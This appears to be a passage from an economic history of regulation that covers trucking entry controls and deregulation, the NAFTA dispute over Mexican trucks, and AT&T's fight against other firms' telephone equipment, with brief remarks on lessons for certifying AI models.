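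Truckers also had to file their rates 30 days in advance, and anyone could inspect and protest them. At first this drove prices down, because every company could see what the others charged. A Philadelphia trucker who had never carried cigars looked up the cigar rate and filed a lower one, hoping to take the business. Within two years the ICC was setting minimum rates. Meanwhile, truckers had formed regional rate bureaus, where they agreed on prices before filing them.

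In most industries, setting rates jointly would be illegal price-fixing. The 1935 Act took truckers outside the Federal Trade Commission's power to correct unfair practices, as Freer (1935) explained in *The Relations of Federal Antitrust Laws to Interstate Motor Transportation*. In 1948 Congress also exempted jointly set rates from the antitrust laws by passing the Reed-Bulwinkle Act over President Truman's veto. A company could still file its own lower rate, but competitors could protest it, and the ICC normally suspended protested rates while it investigated.

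Congress had exempted unprocessed farm products and fish from the certificates and rate controls, so economists could compare trucking rates with and without regulation, much as they had for airlines using flights within California. Moore reports that rates for exempt goods were 20 to 40 percent lower than for the same goods under regulation. The regulated rate for cooked poultry was nearly 50 percent above the unregulated rate for fresh poultry.

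### Stigler's test of truck-weight limits

The states, meanwhile, still controlled the size and weight of trucks. Stigler used these limits in 1971 to test whether regulation followed economic interests. Railroads faced the toughest competition from trucks on short trips, so he expected stricter limits in states where the average rail shipment traveled a short distance. Farmers who owned trucks would want looser limits, and so he expected those where farm trucks were common. He also included the share of highways with a good surface, since heavy trucks damage poor roads. His equation was:

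weight limit = a + b × (farm trucks per 1,000 farm workers) + c × (average rail haul in miles) + d × (percentage of roads with a good surface)

He estimated it separately for four-wheel trucks in 48 states and six-wheel trucks in 46, using limits from 1932 and 1933. His coefficients imply these differences between otherwise similar states:

| Difference between states | Four-wheel limit | Six-wheel limit |
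|---|---|---|
| 100 more farm trucks per 1,000 farm workers | 3,360 lb higher | 4,370 lb higher |
| Average rail haul 100 miles longer | 2,870 lb higher | 7,880 lb higher |
| 10 percentage points more good road | 2,640 lb higher | 2,530 lb higher |
| Share of variation explained | 50% | 24% |

All the differences are in the direction Stigler expected. He described all three factors as statistically significant, but the road-quality result for six-wheel trucks could be due to chance (t = 1.15). Long rail hauls may be more common in large, thinly populated states, which might allow heavier trucks because they have less traffic. The regression does not separate that explanation from railroad lobbying.

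Texas and Louisiana limited a truck to a 7,000-pound load if it served two or more railroad stations, and so competed with the railroad, but allowed 14,000 pounds if it served only one. This difference is hard to justify as road protection, because a truck does the same damage to a road however many stations it serves.

### Why truckers came to defend the system

The railroads did not get the relief they had hoped for. By 1963 their share of intercity freight had fallen to 43 percent, while trucks had nearly 24 percent. Morgan noted that many things besides regulation caused this, but he thought regulation had given truckers the stability to grow. By 1965 the railroads, which had earlier wanted regulation extended to trucking, were asking for less of it. The truckers, many of whom had resisted the ICC in 1934, were content with regulation. In *Deregulation*, Mabley and Strack wrote that the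 industry responded to talk of reform by asking, in effect, why anyone would tamper with success.

Kafoglis, a staff economist at the Council on Wage and Price Stability, where Yandle had also worked, calculated what that success was worth. If a trucker is willing to invest $80,000 for a 10 percent return, but ICC-approved rates produce 12 percent, the extra 2 percent is worth $1,600 a year. A buyer who also wants a 10 percent return would pay $16,000 for the right to earn that extra $1,600. If open competition had held returns to 10 percent, the right would be worth nothing.

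ICC records cover 43 sales between 1967 and 1971 in which only the certificate changed hands. The sellers had paid $776,800 for the certificates and sold them for $3,844,100. They had held them for about ten years on average, so the value grew 17 percent a year, or 13 percent after inflation. At a public auction in 1976, Associated Transport received $20.6 million for rights that its accounts valued at $976,000. Moore had estimated in a preliminary paper that buyers could expect a 35 percent return on such purchases, but Kafoglis thought that figure might rely too much on the near term.

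The ICC replied that it approved over 80 percent of applications and did not count certificates as assets when it set truckers' allowed earnings. Kafoglis answered that most approvals were narrow, such as permission to serve one new factory, and that lawyers advised people who would really compete not to apply. He admitted that his sample was small and included only certificates that someone had wanted to buy. Some buyers were paying to straighten a roundabout route rather than to gain a protected market. But both reasons for buying depended on the ICC's restrictions, and the price of certificates fell close to zero once they became easy to get.

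The sale of certificates also helps explain why companies fought so hard to keep the system. The original owners had paid only the cost of an application. A company that later bought a certificate at full price might earn only an ordinary return, because the seller had already taken the gain, but it would still lose the whole purchase price if Congress opened the industry to new competitors.

Investors also expected deregulation to reduce trucking companies' profits. In *The Incidence of Regulatory Rents in the Motor Carrier Industry*, Rose (1985) found that the companies' share prices fell after announcements about deregulation, which implied a drop in expected profits worth 8 to 19 percent of the companies' total value. This evidence is useful because investors, unlike witnesses before Congress, were risking their own money, but it covers only companies that sold shares.

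Drivers had at least as much at stake. Rose (1987), in *Labor Rent Sharing and Regulation*, found that union drivers earned 50 percent more than nonunion drivers before deregulation and less than 30 percent more afterward, and estimated that union drivers lost a total of $950 million to $1.6 billion a year. Hirsch (1993), in *Trucking Deregulation and Labor Earnings*, found a similar decline in eight years of monthly population surveys. But when he tracked the same people over time, the union pay advantage was much smaller, which suggests that some of the gap reflected differences between the drivers or their jobs. If some of the extra pay attracted better drivers, cutting it could have made the roads less safe.

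### Tired drivers and worn-out trucks

The safety argument for keeping the system was much like the one from 1935. If anyone could start a trucking company, freight rates would fall, and companies would save money by postponing repairs and pushing drivers to work longer. Careful firms would have to do the same or lose their customers. The law already limited drivers' hours, but enforcement was weak, and on this view healthy profits made up for that. In 1965 the ICC had about 250 field staff, or one for every 75 companies under its economic control, and they also had to check the safety of exempt and private trucks.

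That is a serious argument, and Johnson's account of his Colorado trucks gives it some support. But the certificates also made trucks drive more miles. Moore found that some companies had to take detours of hundreds of miles, which could add days to a trip, and others drove home empty because they were not allowed to carry a return load. Restricting entry was also an indirect way to get safe trucks, since companies did not have to spend their extra profit on brakes.

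Supporters of reform included shippers, the consumer advocate Ralph Nader and, once again, Senator Kennedy. Large shippers had wanted the system in 1935, so they too had changed sides. Presidents Ford and Carter appointed ICC commissioners who favored competition, and by the late 1970s the commission was loosening the rules itself. So the truckers and the Teamsters could no longer preserve the old system by blocking a bill, but they persuaded Congress to keep some economic controls.

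The Motor Carrier Act of 1980 made certificates much easier to get and told the ICC to remove most limits on routes and goods. Companies could also change their rates within a set range without ICC approval. The Heritage Foundation's *Time to Complete Trucking Deregulation* puts that range at 10 percent a year, and Moore at 15 percent. Truckers could still agree on rate increases through their bureaus. Congress responded to the safety argument by leaving the safety rules in place and raising the minimum insurance truckers had to carry, so that insurers would have a reason to care how new companies ran their trucks. As with airlines, a separate agency already handled safety, since the Department of Transportation had taken it over from the ICC in 1967.

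Competition then affected prices and pay much as the truckers had predicted. Rates for full truckloads fell about 25 percent after inflation between 1977 and 1982. By 1990 there were more than 40,000 licensed carriers, over twice as many as in 1980. Drivers' pay fell by more than 10 percent relative to other workers' pay.

The effect on safety was harder to measure. Accidents involving heavy trucks rose in the first half of the 1980s, and people worried that companies were cutting safety spending to compete, as Alexander reports in *Motor carrier deregulation and highway safety*. But accident counts alone do not show whether each mile had become more dangerous or trucks were driving more miles.

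Traynor and McCarthy (1991), in *Trucking Deregulation and Highway Safety*, tried to separate these effects. Earlier studies had mostly examined whether lower freight rates led companies to spend less on safety. Traynor and McCarthy's model also included the end of the route restrictions and the change in the miles companies drove. The effects can offset one another, since a company might spend less on maintenance but also send its trucks by shorter routes. Estimating the model with accident data, they found that deregulation had not made the highways less safe and might have made them safer.

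Their result counts against the prediction of a safety collapse. But as with airlines, other things were changing at the same time. Congress was strengthening truck safety law, which could have hidden some harm from competition. Critics of deregulation still dispute the outcome. In *A Look in the Rearview Mirror*, Turner argues from the Teamsters' side that deregulation has harmed public safety for nearly five decades, though most of his case concerns the poor quality of nonunion jobs. Falling pay is a plausible cause of tired driving, since drivers may work longer to make up the money, and limits on hours can prevent this only if they are enforced.

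In the 1980s Congress worked on enforcing truck safety. In 1982 it began giving states money for roadside inspections of trucks. A 1984 law required the Department of Transportation to update its safety standards and create a way to judge whether a trucking company was fit to operate. In 1986 Congress required states to test truck drivers to a national standard and barred drivers from holding licenses from more than one state, a practice some had used to hide bad records. These rules applied to both old and new companies, and none of them limited how many companies could haul freight.

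## Mexican trucks and the North American trade agreement

The 1980 law that made it easy to start a trucking company also covered Mexican and Canadian companies. Canada already admitted American truckers but Mexico did not, so in 1982 Congress stopped new permits for foreign truckers until their governments opened their own markets. President Reagan lifted the ban for Canada almost immediately, but presidents had renewed it for Mexico six times by 1995. This history comes from the NAFTA Arbitral Panel's *In the Matter of Cross-Border Trucking Services* (2001), the ruling in the dispute that followed. The ban began as a trade bargaining tool, and safety became the reason for it only later.

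The North American Free Trade Agreement (NAFTA), which took effect in 1994, was supposed to let Mexican trucks carrying international cargo enter the four US border states from December 18, 1995, and the whole country from 2000. Until then, most could drive only in commercial zones a few miles deep along the border. A Mexican long-haul truck typically transferred its cargo to a shuttle truck, which took it through customs to an American truck on the other side.

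On December 4, 1995, Transportation Secretary Federico Peña said both countries were ready for the opening. Eleven days later the Teamsters sued to stop it. On December 18 Peña announced that the United States would accept Mexican applications but would not finish processing them until the two countries had improved truck safety. By July 1999, the United States had received 184 applications.

### Who wanted the ban

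The Teamsters had made much the same safety argument in the 1970s to defend the old entry controls. By 2014 they represented fewer than one in ten American truck drivers, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Status of Mexican Trucks in the United States* (2014), but they were still strong in hauling new cars and feared that Mexican trucks would deliver cars from Mexican factories. Labor groups also worried that American drivers would lose their jobs because Mexican wages were lower.

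Independent truckers, who usually own one or a few trucks, expected to lose refrigerated cargo and fresh produce to Mexican competitors. Many had worked for decades in an open market because produce hauling was exempt from those entry controls, but they opposed opening that market to Mexican truckers.

The American Trucking Associations supported an open border (Patton, *Mexico Pilot Effective but Limited, Says DOT Inspector General*, 2014). One likely reason is that larger companies could gain from business in both countries. Most American firms offering service in Mexico already worked with a Mexican partner, and the United States told the arbitrators that Mexican truckers were worried about better-financed American competitors.

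After the arbitrators ruled against the ban in 2001, the Teamsters and their allies asked the government to keep it and let Mexico put up barriers against American products in return, according to a news story from that year, *NAFTA Ruling Opens Border to Mexican Trucks*. They were asking to exclude Mexican trucks at the expense of other American exporters.

### The safety case

Roadside inspectors can order a truck or driver "out of service", meaning neither may continue until the problem is fixed. In the three weeks from December 18, 1995, inspectors ordered 56 percent of the Mexican trucks they examined out of service, compared with 28 percent of American trucks, according to the Congressional Research Service's *North American Free Trade Agreement (NAFTA)* (2004). *North American Free Trade Agreement (NAFTA) Implementation* (Frittelli, 2010) reports that the Mexican rate was 45 percent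 in 1996, 59 percent in 1998 and 37 percent in fiscal 2000. American officials also described a Mexican truck that spilled hazardous material in late 1995. The truck had faulty brakes and bald tires, and its driver was 16 and uninsured.

The inspection rates have two weaknesses. Inspectors pick out trucks that look defective, which raises the rate for every country. Most of the Mexican trucks were border shuttles, whose owners tend to use old equipment because the trucks spend hours idling in customs lines. Mexico argued that its long-haul trucks were better. The United States replied that shuttles used the same roads as everyone else, and that Mexico had not shown its long-haul trucks to be safer.

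The stronger American argument was that the government could not get adequate safety records on Mexican trucking companies. An American company got its permit by certifying that it knew and followed the safety rules. The government could then look up the company's accident history, inspect its drivers' logbooks and fine it for violations. It could do very little of this with a Mexican company. Mexico had no specific limits on driving hours and required logbooks only for hazardous cargo, so border inspectors could not reliably tell how long a driver had been driving. The Mexican government was still registering its trucking companies and could not link violations to the companies and drivers responsible. American officials had no right to audit offices in Mexico. They argued that checking companies one at a time could not work until Mexico had a comparable safety system, and that they could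 not inspect every truck at the border.

### The 2001 ruling

NAFTA required each country to treat the others' service companies no less favorably than its own "in like circumstances". The United States argued that Mexican companies were in different circumstances because they worked under weaker rules at home. In February 2001 the five arbitrators unanimously rejected this reading. They reasoned that few service companies would ever qualify for equal treatment if their countries' rules had to be nearly identical first. Under the ruling, the United States could treat Mexican truckers differently for safety reasons, but only as far as safety required.

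The arbitration panel found no evidence that the United States had considered anything milder than a complete ban. The exceptions to the ban suggested that milder measures existed. About 160 American-owned companies based in Mexico could already drive throughout the United States, as could five Mexican companies that had held permits since before 1982. Until 2000, American companies could also lease Mexican trucks with their drivers.

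The government had also kept Mexicans from owning American trucking companies that carried international cargo. At the hearing, its representative conceded that this restriction had nothing to do with safety, but said the government would lift it once the safety dispute ended. The ban therefore covered more than the safety argument could justify, though the concern about trucks may still have been sincere.

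The day before the hearing, the United States asked the NAFTA Arbitral Panel to appoint a board of scientific experts. The board would have examined whether border inspections could enforce American rules and whether the failure rates of shuttle trucks could be used to judge long-haul trucks. The panel declined, writing in its ruling that the two countries did not seriously disagree about how their regulatory systems differed. Its decision was therefore about trade law and did not determine how dangerous Mexican trucks were.

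Under the ruling, the United States did not have to approve any particular company. It could reject applicants that were unable to follow its rules and could set special requirements for Mexican companies, as long as it acted in good faith on a real safety concern and reviewed each application individually.

### Congress's conditions and the first pilot

Later in 2001, Congress barred the new truck-safety agency, the Federal Motor Carrier Safety Administration (FMCSA), from spending money on Mexican long-haul applications until the agency met several conditions. It had to examine each company's drug testing, driver records, insurance and maintenance before letting the company start, and do half of these examinations in Mexico. The company then had to pass a full review within 18 months. Its trucks had to carry an inspection decal that expired after 90 days.

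American truckers already had to limit their driving hours, keep logbooks and test drivers for drugs, so asking Mexican companies to do the same extended existing rules to them. But American companies could certify themselves and start work, and they did not need a new decal every 90 days. The extra checks on Mexican companies had a reasonable purpose, since American officials could not rely on Mexican oversight, but they also made it more expensive for those companies to compete.

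The Transportation Department announced in November 2002 that it had met the conditions. An environmental lawsuit then held up the opening until the Supreme Court ruled for the government in 2004. In September 2007 the department began a trial for up to 100 Mexican companies, and Mexico admitted American trucks in return.

About 775 companies applied, and the agency rejected 340 for incomplete applications. Of the 100 it audited, 32 failed. After a year, 29 had received permits, and their trucks had crossed the border 12,516 times. Only 1,439 of those trips went beyond the commercial zones, nearly all to Texas and California. Inspectors ordered about 12 percent of the trucks and 0.25 percent of the drivers out of service, compared with about 22 percent and 7 percent for American trucks and drivers. But the participants knew that officials would check them at the border, so they had more reason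 than most truckers to keep everything in order.

Mexican trucks outside the trial had improved as well. In 2008 inspectors ordered 20.9 percent of all Mexican trucks they examined out of service, compared with 22.7 percent of American trucks. Since 1995 the government had spent more than $500 million on border inspection stations, and it had hired hundreds of inspectors and auditors. The old gap in vehicle defects had closed without a ban on the shuttle trucks that had caused most of the concern.

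The Teamsters and environmental groups sued to stop the trial. In December 2007 Congress prohibited spending money "to establish" such a program, but the Bush administration kept it going, arguing that it was already established. Congress ended it in March 2009 with wording that closed this loophole. Mexico responded with tariffs of 10 to 45 percent on 90 American products, covering $2.4 billion in trade and including fruit, vegetables, home appliances and paper.

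### The second pilot

In October 2011, the Obama administration began another trial, which the U.S. Department of Transportation described as the first step in a negotiated settlement of the tariff dispute. It ran for three years and excluded buses and hazardous cargo. Once a company passed an audit, inspectors checked its trucks and drivers at every entry into the United States for at least three months. Inspections then fell to the normal rate for Mexican trucks. To get a permanent permit, a company had to earn a satisfactory rating in a full review within 18 months. Electronic devices tracked the trucks and recorded drivers' hours.

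The agency judged safety mainly by inspections, because crashes were too rare to give a reliable comparison. The Transportation Department's inspector general, its internal watchdog, checked the results in the DOT Office of Inspector General's *FMCSA Adequately Monitored Its NAFTA Cross-Border Trucking Pilot Program* (2014). Its figures cover all three years:

| Companies | Drivers out of service | Trucks out of service | Inspections per truck |
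|---|---|---|---|
| Mexican companies in the pilot | 0.2% | 8.9% | 45.1 |
| American companies | 5.3% | 22.0% | 2.3 |
| Canadian companies | 3.7% | 12.5% | 2.4 |
| American-owned companies based in Mexico | 1.7% | 18.0% | 7.9 |
| Mexican-owned companies based in the United States | 1.6% | 17.6% | 5.1 |

The inspector general confirmed that the participants had operated safely, but concluded that nobody could use the results to predict how other Mexican companies would perform. It is probably the closest thing in this dispute to an independent tester, since it had criticized the program in audits in 2011 and 2012 and made nine recommendations for better oversight.

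The agency had planned for 46 companies to take part. Thirty-seven applied, 15 joined and 13 remained at the end. The agency had wanted at least 4,100 inspections and counted 5,545, but two companies accounted for 80 percent of them. The busiest company mainly delivered Toyota parts to a site within two miles of the border. By June 2014 it had made 13,598 trips, 99 of them beyond the commercial zone, and inspectors had examined its trucks 18 times on those longer trips. The auditors calculated that a sample of 15 companies would have been large enough if no more than 18 Mexican companies were ever likely to want long-haul work, but 37 had already applied.

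The agency replied that few Mexican companies could make money on long trips, because they could not carry freight between two American cities and often had no cargo for the return journey. It also pointed to more than 1,000 other companies, based in Mexico or Mexican-owned, whose records were at least as good as those of American companies. The DOT Office of Inspector General verified the agency's calculations for them but did not test whether these companies were comparable to future applicants, because Congress had limited its audit to the pilot.

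Agency officials said that so few companies had joined the second trial partly because the first had been canceled. Opponents of the border opening had therefore helped cause the shortage of evidence that they later used against it. Representative Peter DeFazio, a Democrat who wanted the program stopped, responded to the audit by saying "we still don't know the answer" (Transport Topics, *Fate of Cross-Border Trucking Still Unclear*). The government opened the border to Mexican long-haul companies anyway.

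The United States–Mexico–Canada Agreement, which replaced NAFTA in July 2020, lets the United States limit long-haul permits for Mexican companies if it finds that they cause or threaten material harm to American trucking companies or drivers. Mexican trucks must still follow American safety rules, but the government can now restrict them for commercial reasons without claiming that they are dangerous.

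### Refusing a country's trucks or testing each company

In the first pilot's audits, 32 of 100 companies failed, so the American concern had some basis. But a blanket ban would also have kept out the 68 that passed. Auditing each company was a narrower remedy that still let the government turn away those that were not ready.

It also makes the inspector general's objection less serious. A government needs a representative sample to know how safe Mexican companies are in general, for example before relaxing its checks. It can do without that estimate if it audits every newcomer and can withdraw permits later. In the second pilot, the agency had rejected 14 applicants by the end of 2013, four of them for having driven beyond the commercial zone without permission, and one participant later lost its permit. However, the audit may not predict safe driving on long trips, and 18 inspections of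 the busiest company's long trips are little evidence that it does.

Individual testing can still become a barrier if it costs too much or nobody can pass. Nine of the 13 companies left at the end of the second pilot had permanent permits, so passing was possible, though only for a small group willing to put up with frequent inspections. Proposals to test all capable AI models, whatever their country of origin, also rely on examining each product, and would need similar safeguards against tests that mainly keep rivals out.

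Part of the records problem that the United States raised in 2000 remained. The agency had accepted Mexico's federal truck licenses as equivalent to American ones and could see some traffic violations from Mexico. But a driver might also hold a license from a Mexican state. In a letter published by FMCSA (2014), its advisory committee noted that the agency had been unable to get the driving records for those licenses.

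## The telephone monopoly's claim that other firms' equipment would harm the network

Telephone regulators replaced a complete ban on other firms' equipment with tests of each product long before American officials began auditing Mexican trucking companies one by one. The Bell System, which ran most of the American telephone network for much of the twentieth century, had imposed the ban. It consisted of the American Telephone and Telegraph Company (AT&T), its local telephone companies, its equipment maker, Western Electric, and its research arm, Bell Laboratories. Before its breakup in the 1980s, it had more than 85 percent of local service and 82 percent of the market for telephone equipment, according to Lawrence's *Can Telecommunications Regulation Inform Emerging Regulatory Approaches To Generative AI?* Lawrence wrote as policy director of the Justice Department's Antitrust Division,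 which had sued to break the company up.

Bell customers rented their telephones and could not attach anything that the company had not supplied. This ban appeared in private contracts as early as 1899, according to *The Myth of Hush-A-Phone v. United States* (Tran, 2019). From 1913 it was also in the company's tariffs, the prices and terms of service that a telephone company files with its regulators. Customers who ignored it could lose their telephone service. The online History of Computer Communications reports that AT&T thought the ban applied even to a plastic cover on the telephone book in a public booth.

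AT&T defended the ban by arguing that other firms' devices could injure its workers and spoil service for everyone else on the network.

### How a bad device could do harm

Other firms' equipment could endanger telephone workers. Technicians handled cables with bare hands because rubber gloves are too clumsy for splicing fine wire, and one cable could hold 2,700 pairs of wires. A faulty device could put 110 volts from a wall socket onto one of those pairs. The protective equipment on telephone lines would usually not react to 110 volts, so the next technician to touch the wire might die. *Transmission and Protection Considerations*, a chapter by a panel of engineers in a National Academy of Sciences study that the government commissioned in 1969, describes this hazard and several others. The panel thought high voltage was perhaps the easiest to prevent, since it could enter only where the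 customer's device met the line.

A device could also send too strong a signal. Long-distance systems carried more than a thousand calls at once through shared amplifiers. Background noise drowned out signals that were too weak, while the amplifiers distorted signals that were too strong and spilled noise into other people's calls. Engineers had calculated the best level between the two, and AT&T derived its tariff limit from it. The levels below are in dBm, or decibels relative to one milliwatt, and each drop of 10 decibels cuts the power to a tenth.

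| Step in the calculation | Level |
|---|---|
| Average power per channel that gives the clearest calls | −16 dBm |
| Allow 3 more, because people take turns speaking and some channels are idle | −13 dBm |
| Allow 1 more for the loss between the local exchange and the long-distance system | −12 dBm |

The limit of −12 dBm, averaged over any three seconds, is about 0.06 milliwatts. People who were only talking had no reason to exceed it, but people sending computer data did, because a stronger signal reduced their errors, though it also added noise for everyone else.

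Poorly built equipment could also let neighbors overhear each other. The two wires in a telephone pair are electrically balanced so that they do not pick up signals from the pairs beside them. Grounding one wire of a pair worsened this interference by 20 decibels, a hundredfold increase in power. If two pairs had this fault, the increase could reach 60 decibels, or a millionfold. The owner of the faulty device might notice nothing, so the problem could last a long time. A device could also disconnect a call or cause a billing error if it produced a tone similar to the 2,600-hertz one that the long-distance network used to control calls.

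The panel agreed that all of these dangers were real and judged the signal limits in AT&T's tariffs reasonable. But the dangers depended on a device's voltage, signals and wiring, while the tariffs banned devices based on who supplied them.

### The Hush-A-Phone

The Hush-A-Phone, the product that first brought the ban before a federal appeals court, could not have caused any of this harm. It was a cup that snapped onto a telephone's mouthpiece so that people nearby could not overhear the conversation. About 40,000 were in use in early 1950, roughly one for every 900 Bell telephones.

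Tran shows that Hush-A-Phone brought the case, though popular accounts often say that AT&T sued the small company. Bell companies had been telling shops and customers that the cup violated their tariffs, and some distributors had stopped selling it. In December 1948 Hush-A-Phone complained to the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), the agency that regulated interstate telephone service. The FCC held hearings in 1950 and heard final arguments in November 1951, then took more than four years to decide.

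The FCC decided for AT&T in December 1955. It agreed that the cup did not physically damage the telephone system, and it rejected as "largely conjectural" the company's only claim of a physical effect, that people would leave their telephones off the hook because the attachment was clumsy. But a person who pressed the cup to their face for privacy sounded up to 13 decibels quieter and somewhat distorted at the other end. The FCC called this a public detriment and upheld the ban.

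The appeals court reversed the decision in 1956. AT&T had conceded that a customer could get privacy by cupping a hand around the mouthpiece, which muffled the voice much as the Hush-A-Phone did. Judge Bazelon (1956) noted in *Hush-a-phone Corporation and Harry C. Tuttle v. United States of America* that a hand might distort the voice even more, because the Hush-A-Phone had filters and air holes. Only the two people on the call noticed the difference in either case. The court held that a customer was entitled to use a telephone in ways that were "privately beneficial without being publicly detrimental".

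In a footnote to his opinion, Bazelon objected that AT&T could sell its own accessories until the FCC ordered it to stop, while a competitor could not sell a rival accessory until the FCC gave permission. He called this "inherently unfair", and the FCC's years of delay made it worse. As long as the newcomer had the burden of proof, the incumbent could gain several years of protection from competition by making a safety claim, even if the claim was eventually rejected.

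In February 1957 the FCC ordered AT&T to allow any device that did not injure its workers, its equipment or the public's use of the telephone system. AT&T changed its tariff as little as it could, and still banned any device that connected electrically to a telephone line or linked one to another communications system.

### Carterfone

Thomas Carter, a Texas inventor, sold a device of the second kind. The Carterfone let someone on an oil rig or a ranch talk by two-way radio to a person on an ordinary telephone. An operator at the radio base station placed the telephone handset in a cradle, which passed the conversation between the two systems without a direct electrical connection. Carter sold about 3,500 between 1959 and 1966. The telephone companies told customers that the device was illegal under the tariff and threatened to end their service, so Carter filed an antitrust suit. The court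 sent the technical questions to the FCC.

The oil industry's trade association and a retailers' group, whose members wanted such equipment, supported Carter. The other telephone companies supported AT&T. AT&T's main argument had moved beyond physical damage to what it called system responsibility. It said it needed absolute control over every part of the network to make the system work. If other firms supplied some parts, it argued, nobody would be clearly responsible for a fault, and those firms would resist improvements that made their products obsolete.

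The FCC's hearing examiner found that the Carterfone did no material harm and that AT&T should not be able to ban it, but saw enough danger in other devices to leave the general ban in place. In June 1968 the commissioners struck down the whole ban and invited AT&T to propose new rules against equipment that caused actual harm. Writing for them in *Use of the Carterfone Device in Message Toll Telephone Service*, Johnson (1968) said the tariff was unreasonable because it banned harmless devices along with harmful ones, and AT&T had not shown that it needed to do this to run the network. Johnson compared the telephone system to a space probe, which can use parts from many suppliers. If AT&T improved the network, it could revise its technical standards, and the owners of older devices would have to rebuild them or stop using them.

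The Supreme Court of California later relied on this decision in ruling that a ban on a device required proof that it harmed the network or probably would. Showing that it might cause harm was not enough. That standard works well for a telephone attachment, which engineers can test cheaply before many people buy it, but would be riskier for a product whose first failure could be a disaster.

### The protective device

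AT&T's new tariffs took effect in January 1969. Customers could now connect other firms' equipment electrically, but only through a protective device from the telephone company. The version for computer equipment limited the power of the signal that reached the network. According to History of Computer Communications' *AT&T and Computer Inquiry I 1969*, only the telephone company could supply the equipment that dialed numbers and sent the other signals controlling a call. An ordinary telephone performs these functions, so customers still could not replace their Bell telephones with another firm's.

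Competitors objected that AT&T was again assuming harm in advance by banning all outside dialing equipment, whether or not it was dangerous. The FCC let the tariffs take effect anyway.

The device also raised rivals' costs while leaving AT&T's almost unchanged, because customers who rented AT&T's equipment did not have to pay for it. Higdon (1992), in *Exactly What Was Carterfone?*, a post on an online telephone forum, recalled that connecting an answering machine at home cost $100 for installation and another $5.50 a month. Those figures are one annoyed customer's memory of prices from years earlier.

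Litton, which had entered the telephone equipment business, sued AT&T in 1976. It argued that AT&T had opposed certifying safe equipment, the alternative to requiring a connecting device, in bad faith, and had driven Litton out of the market while the dispute continued. After a five-month jury trial, Litton won a judgment of $276.8 million, according to the trial judge, Conner (1985). In *Litton Systems Inc v. American Telephone and Telegraph Company*, the appeals court gave weight to the FCC's eventual finding that the network had never needed the device. Some customers had long connected other firms' equipment without one, with "no demonstration of ... harm".

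The verdict is strong evidence about AT&T's conduct, but it doesn't show that AT&T invented the dangers, which came from the physics of the network.

### The 1970 Academy study

After the Carterfone decision, the FCC wanted technical advice from outside the industry dispute. It asked the National Academy of Sciences whether telephone companies needed to supply the dialing equipment and connecting devices themselves, what standards connected equipment should meet, and who should administer those standards. The Academy's *A Technical Analysis of the Common Carrier/User Interconnections Area* (1970) gave each side some of what it wanted.

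The panel concluded that uncontrolled connection would harm the network and that AT&T's technical limits had a sound basis. It also found that engineers could specify the possible harms clearly enough for people with ordinary technical skills to guard against them. Two remedies could therefore provide enough protection, separately or together. Customers could use the protective devices that AT&T's tariffs required, or the government could authorize a program of standards and enforced certification covering the equipment, its installation and its maintenance. The panel saw no technical reason why either would significantly slow innovation, and it thought certification would give customers more room to innovate. It left the choice between them, which involved economics and the structure of the industry, to others.

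AT&T, Bell Laboratories and another telephone company each had an executive on the panel. It also had members from Xerox, the computer maker Univac and a railroad, all of which had reasons to want other equipment on the network, and its chairman came from MITRE, a research organization. The panel relied heavily on papers and briefings from the organizations involved. Its report is still better evidence than any company's own statement, because people with opposing interests agreed that the danger was real and that certification could control it.

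The History of Computer Communications reports that a second firm, Dittberner Associates, studied the question for the FCC and concluded that manufacturers could easily build the protective circuits into their own products. In April 1975 the California Public Utilities Commission (1975) also found that certifying data equipment and accessories would protect the network adequately.

Certification depended on specifying the harms, as the panel had pointed out. A laboratory can measure a device's voltage and signal strength and compare them with published limits. It is much harder to rule out a hidden weakness in software, which later became the worry about Chinese network equipment. A certification program for AI models would need limits that testers could measure about as clearly as voltage.

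### Registration under Part 68

In October 1975 the FCC decided to let customers connect any maker's equipment directly, without AT&T's device, if the equipment met technical limits. The procedures filled 112 pages. They became Part 68 of the commission's rules, and the FCC's *2000 Biennial Regulatory Review of Part 68* (2000) describes them as a compromise. A manufacturer had to show that its product would not cause any of four kinds of harm:

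- electrical hazards to telephone company workers
- damage to telephone company equipment
- faults in billing equipment
- worse service for anyone other than the device's user and the person on the other end of the call

The last item followed the reasoning in the Hush-A-Phone case by leaving people free to make their own calls sound bad. For the same reason, Part 68 left quality to the market and consumer law.

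Registered products had to stay within limits on dangerous voltage, leakage current, signal power and line balance. The FCC took many of these limits from the telephone companies' internal standards, because hardly anyone else had the expertise in the 1970s. Manufacturers also had to test products under simulated shipping and handling. The same criteria applied whoever made the equipment, whereas AT&T's earlier rules had put the whole burden on its rivals' customers.

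Part 68 mainly required telephone companies to let people connect equipment that met the limits. A manufacturer could ignore the rules, but then its customers had no right to connect its product, so few people would buy it. Regulators could therefore enforce the rules effectively without monitoring every manufacturer.

North Carolina's utilities commission immediately appealed the FCC's registration program, and other states and their national association joined the case. Many states wanted to protect the equipment rentals that helped their telephone companies keep local rates low. The courts sided with the FCC, and registration took full effect in 1977.

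### From banning devices to asking for relief

While AT&T was losing the argument over equipment, it also faced competition in long-distance service. Racster, Wong and Guldmann (1984) name three FCC decisions that opened that market. One concerned MCI, a small company that wanted to sell private lines between Chicago and St. Louis. MCI had no wires to its customers' offices, so it depended on AT&T's local companies to connect them.

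In March 1974 MCI sued AT&T, accusing it of 22 types of misconduct, including refusing connections, pricing below cost and negotiating in bad faith (Cudahy, 1983, *MCI Communications Corp. v. AT&T Co.*). A jury sided with MCI in 1980, and the judgment came to $1.8 billion after damages were tripled, as antitrust law provides. The appeals court ordered a new trial on damages. In 1985 a second jury awarded $37.7 million before tripling, and nothing for MCI's losses on its later long-distance service (Los Angeles Times, *MCI's Damage Award Only $37.7 Million in AT&T Antitrust Case*). AT&T had broken the law, but MCI's losses were probably far smaller than it had claimed.

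AT&T also sought help from Congress, promoting the Consumer Communications Reform Act in 1976. The bill, which opponents called the Bell bill, would have made it much harder for the FCC to approve long-distance competitors and given the states control over the equipment that customers connected. AT&T defended this request to exclude competitors mainly on economic grounds. It argued that long-distance profits kept home telephone bills low and that competitors would take the profitable routes without helping to pay for the rest. The regulated airlines were then making a similar argument about service to small towns. Many members of Congress sponsored the bill, but it never passed.

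The Justice Department had begun its own antitrust suit in 1974. It argued, in effect, that AT&T was using its hold on local service to keep competitors out of equipment and long distance. In September 1981, after the government had presented its evidence, AT&T asked Judge Harold Greene to dismiss the case, and he refused. In January 1982 AT&T agreed to give up its local telephone companies, which became seven independent regional companies in 1984. AT&T kept its long-distance business and Western Electric. The agreement also ended a 1956 settlement that had kept AT&T out of the computer business.

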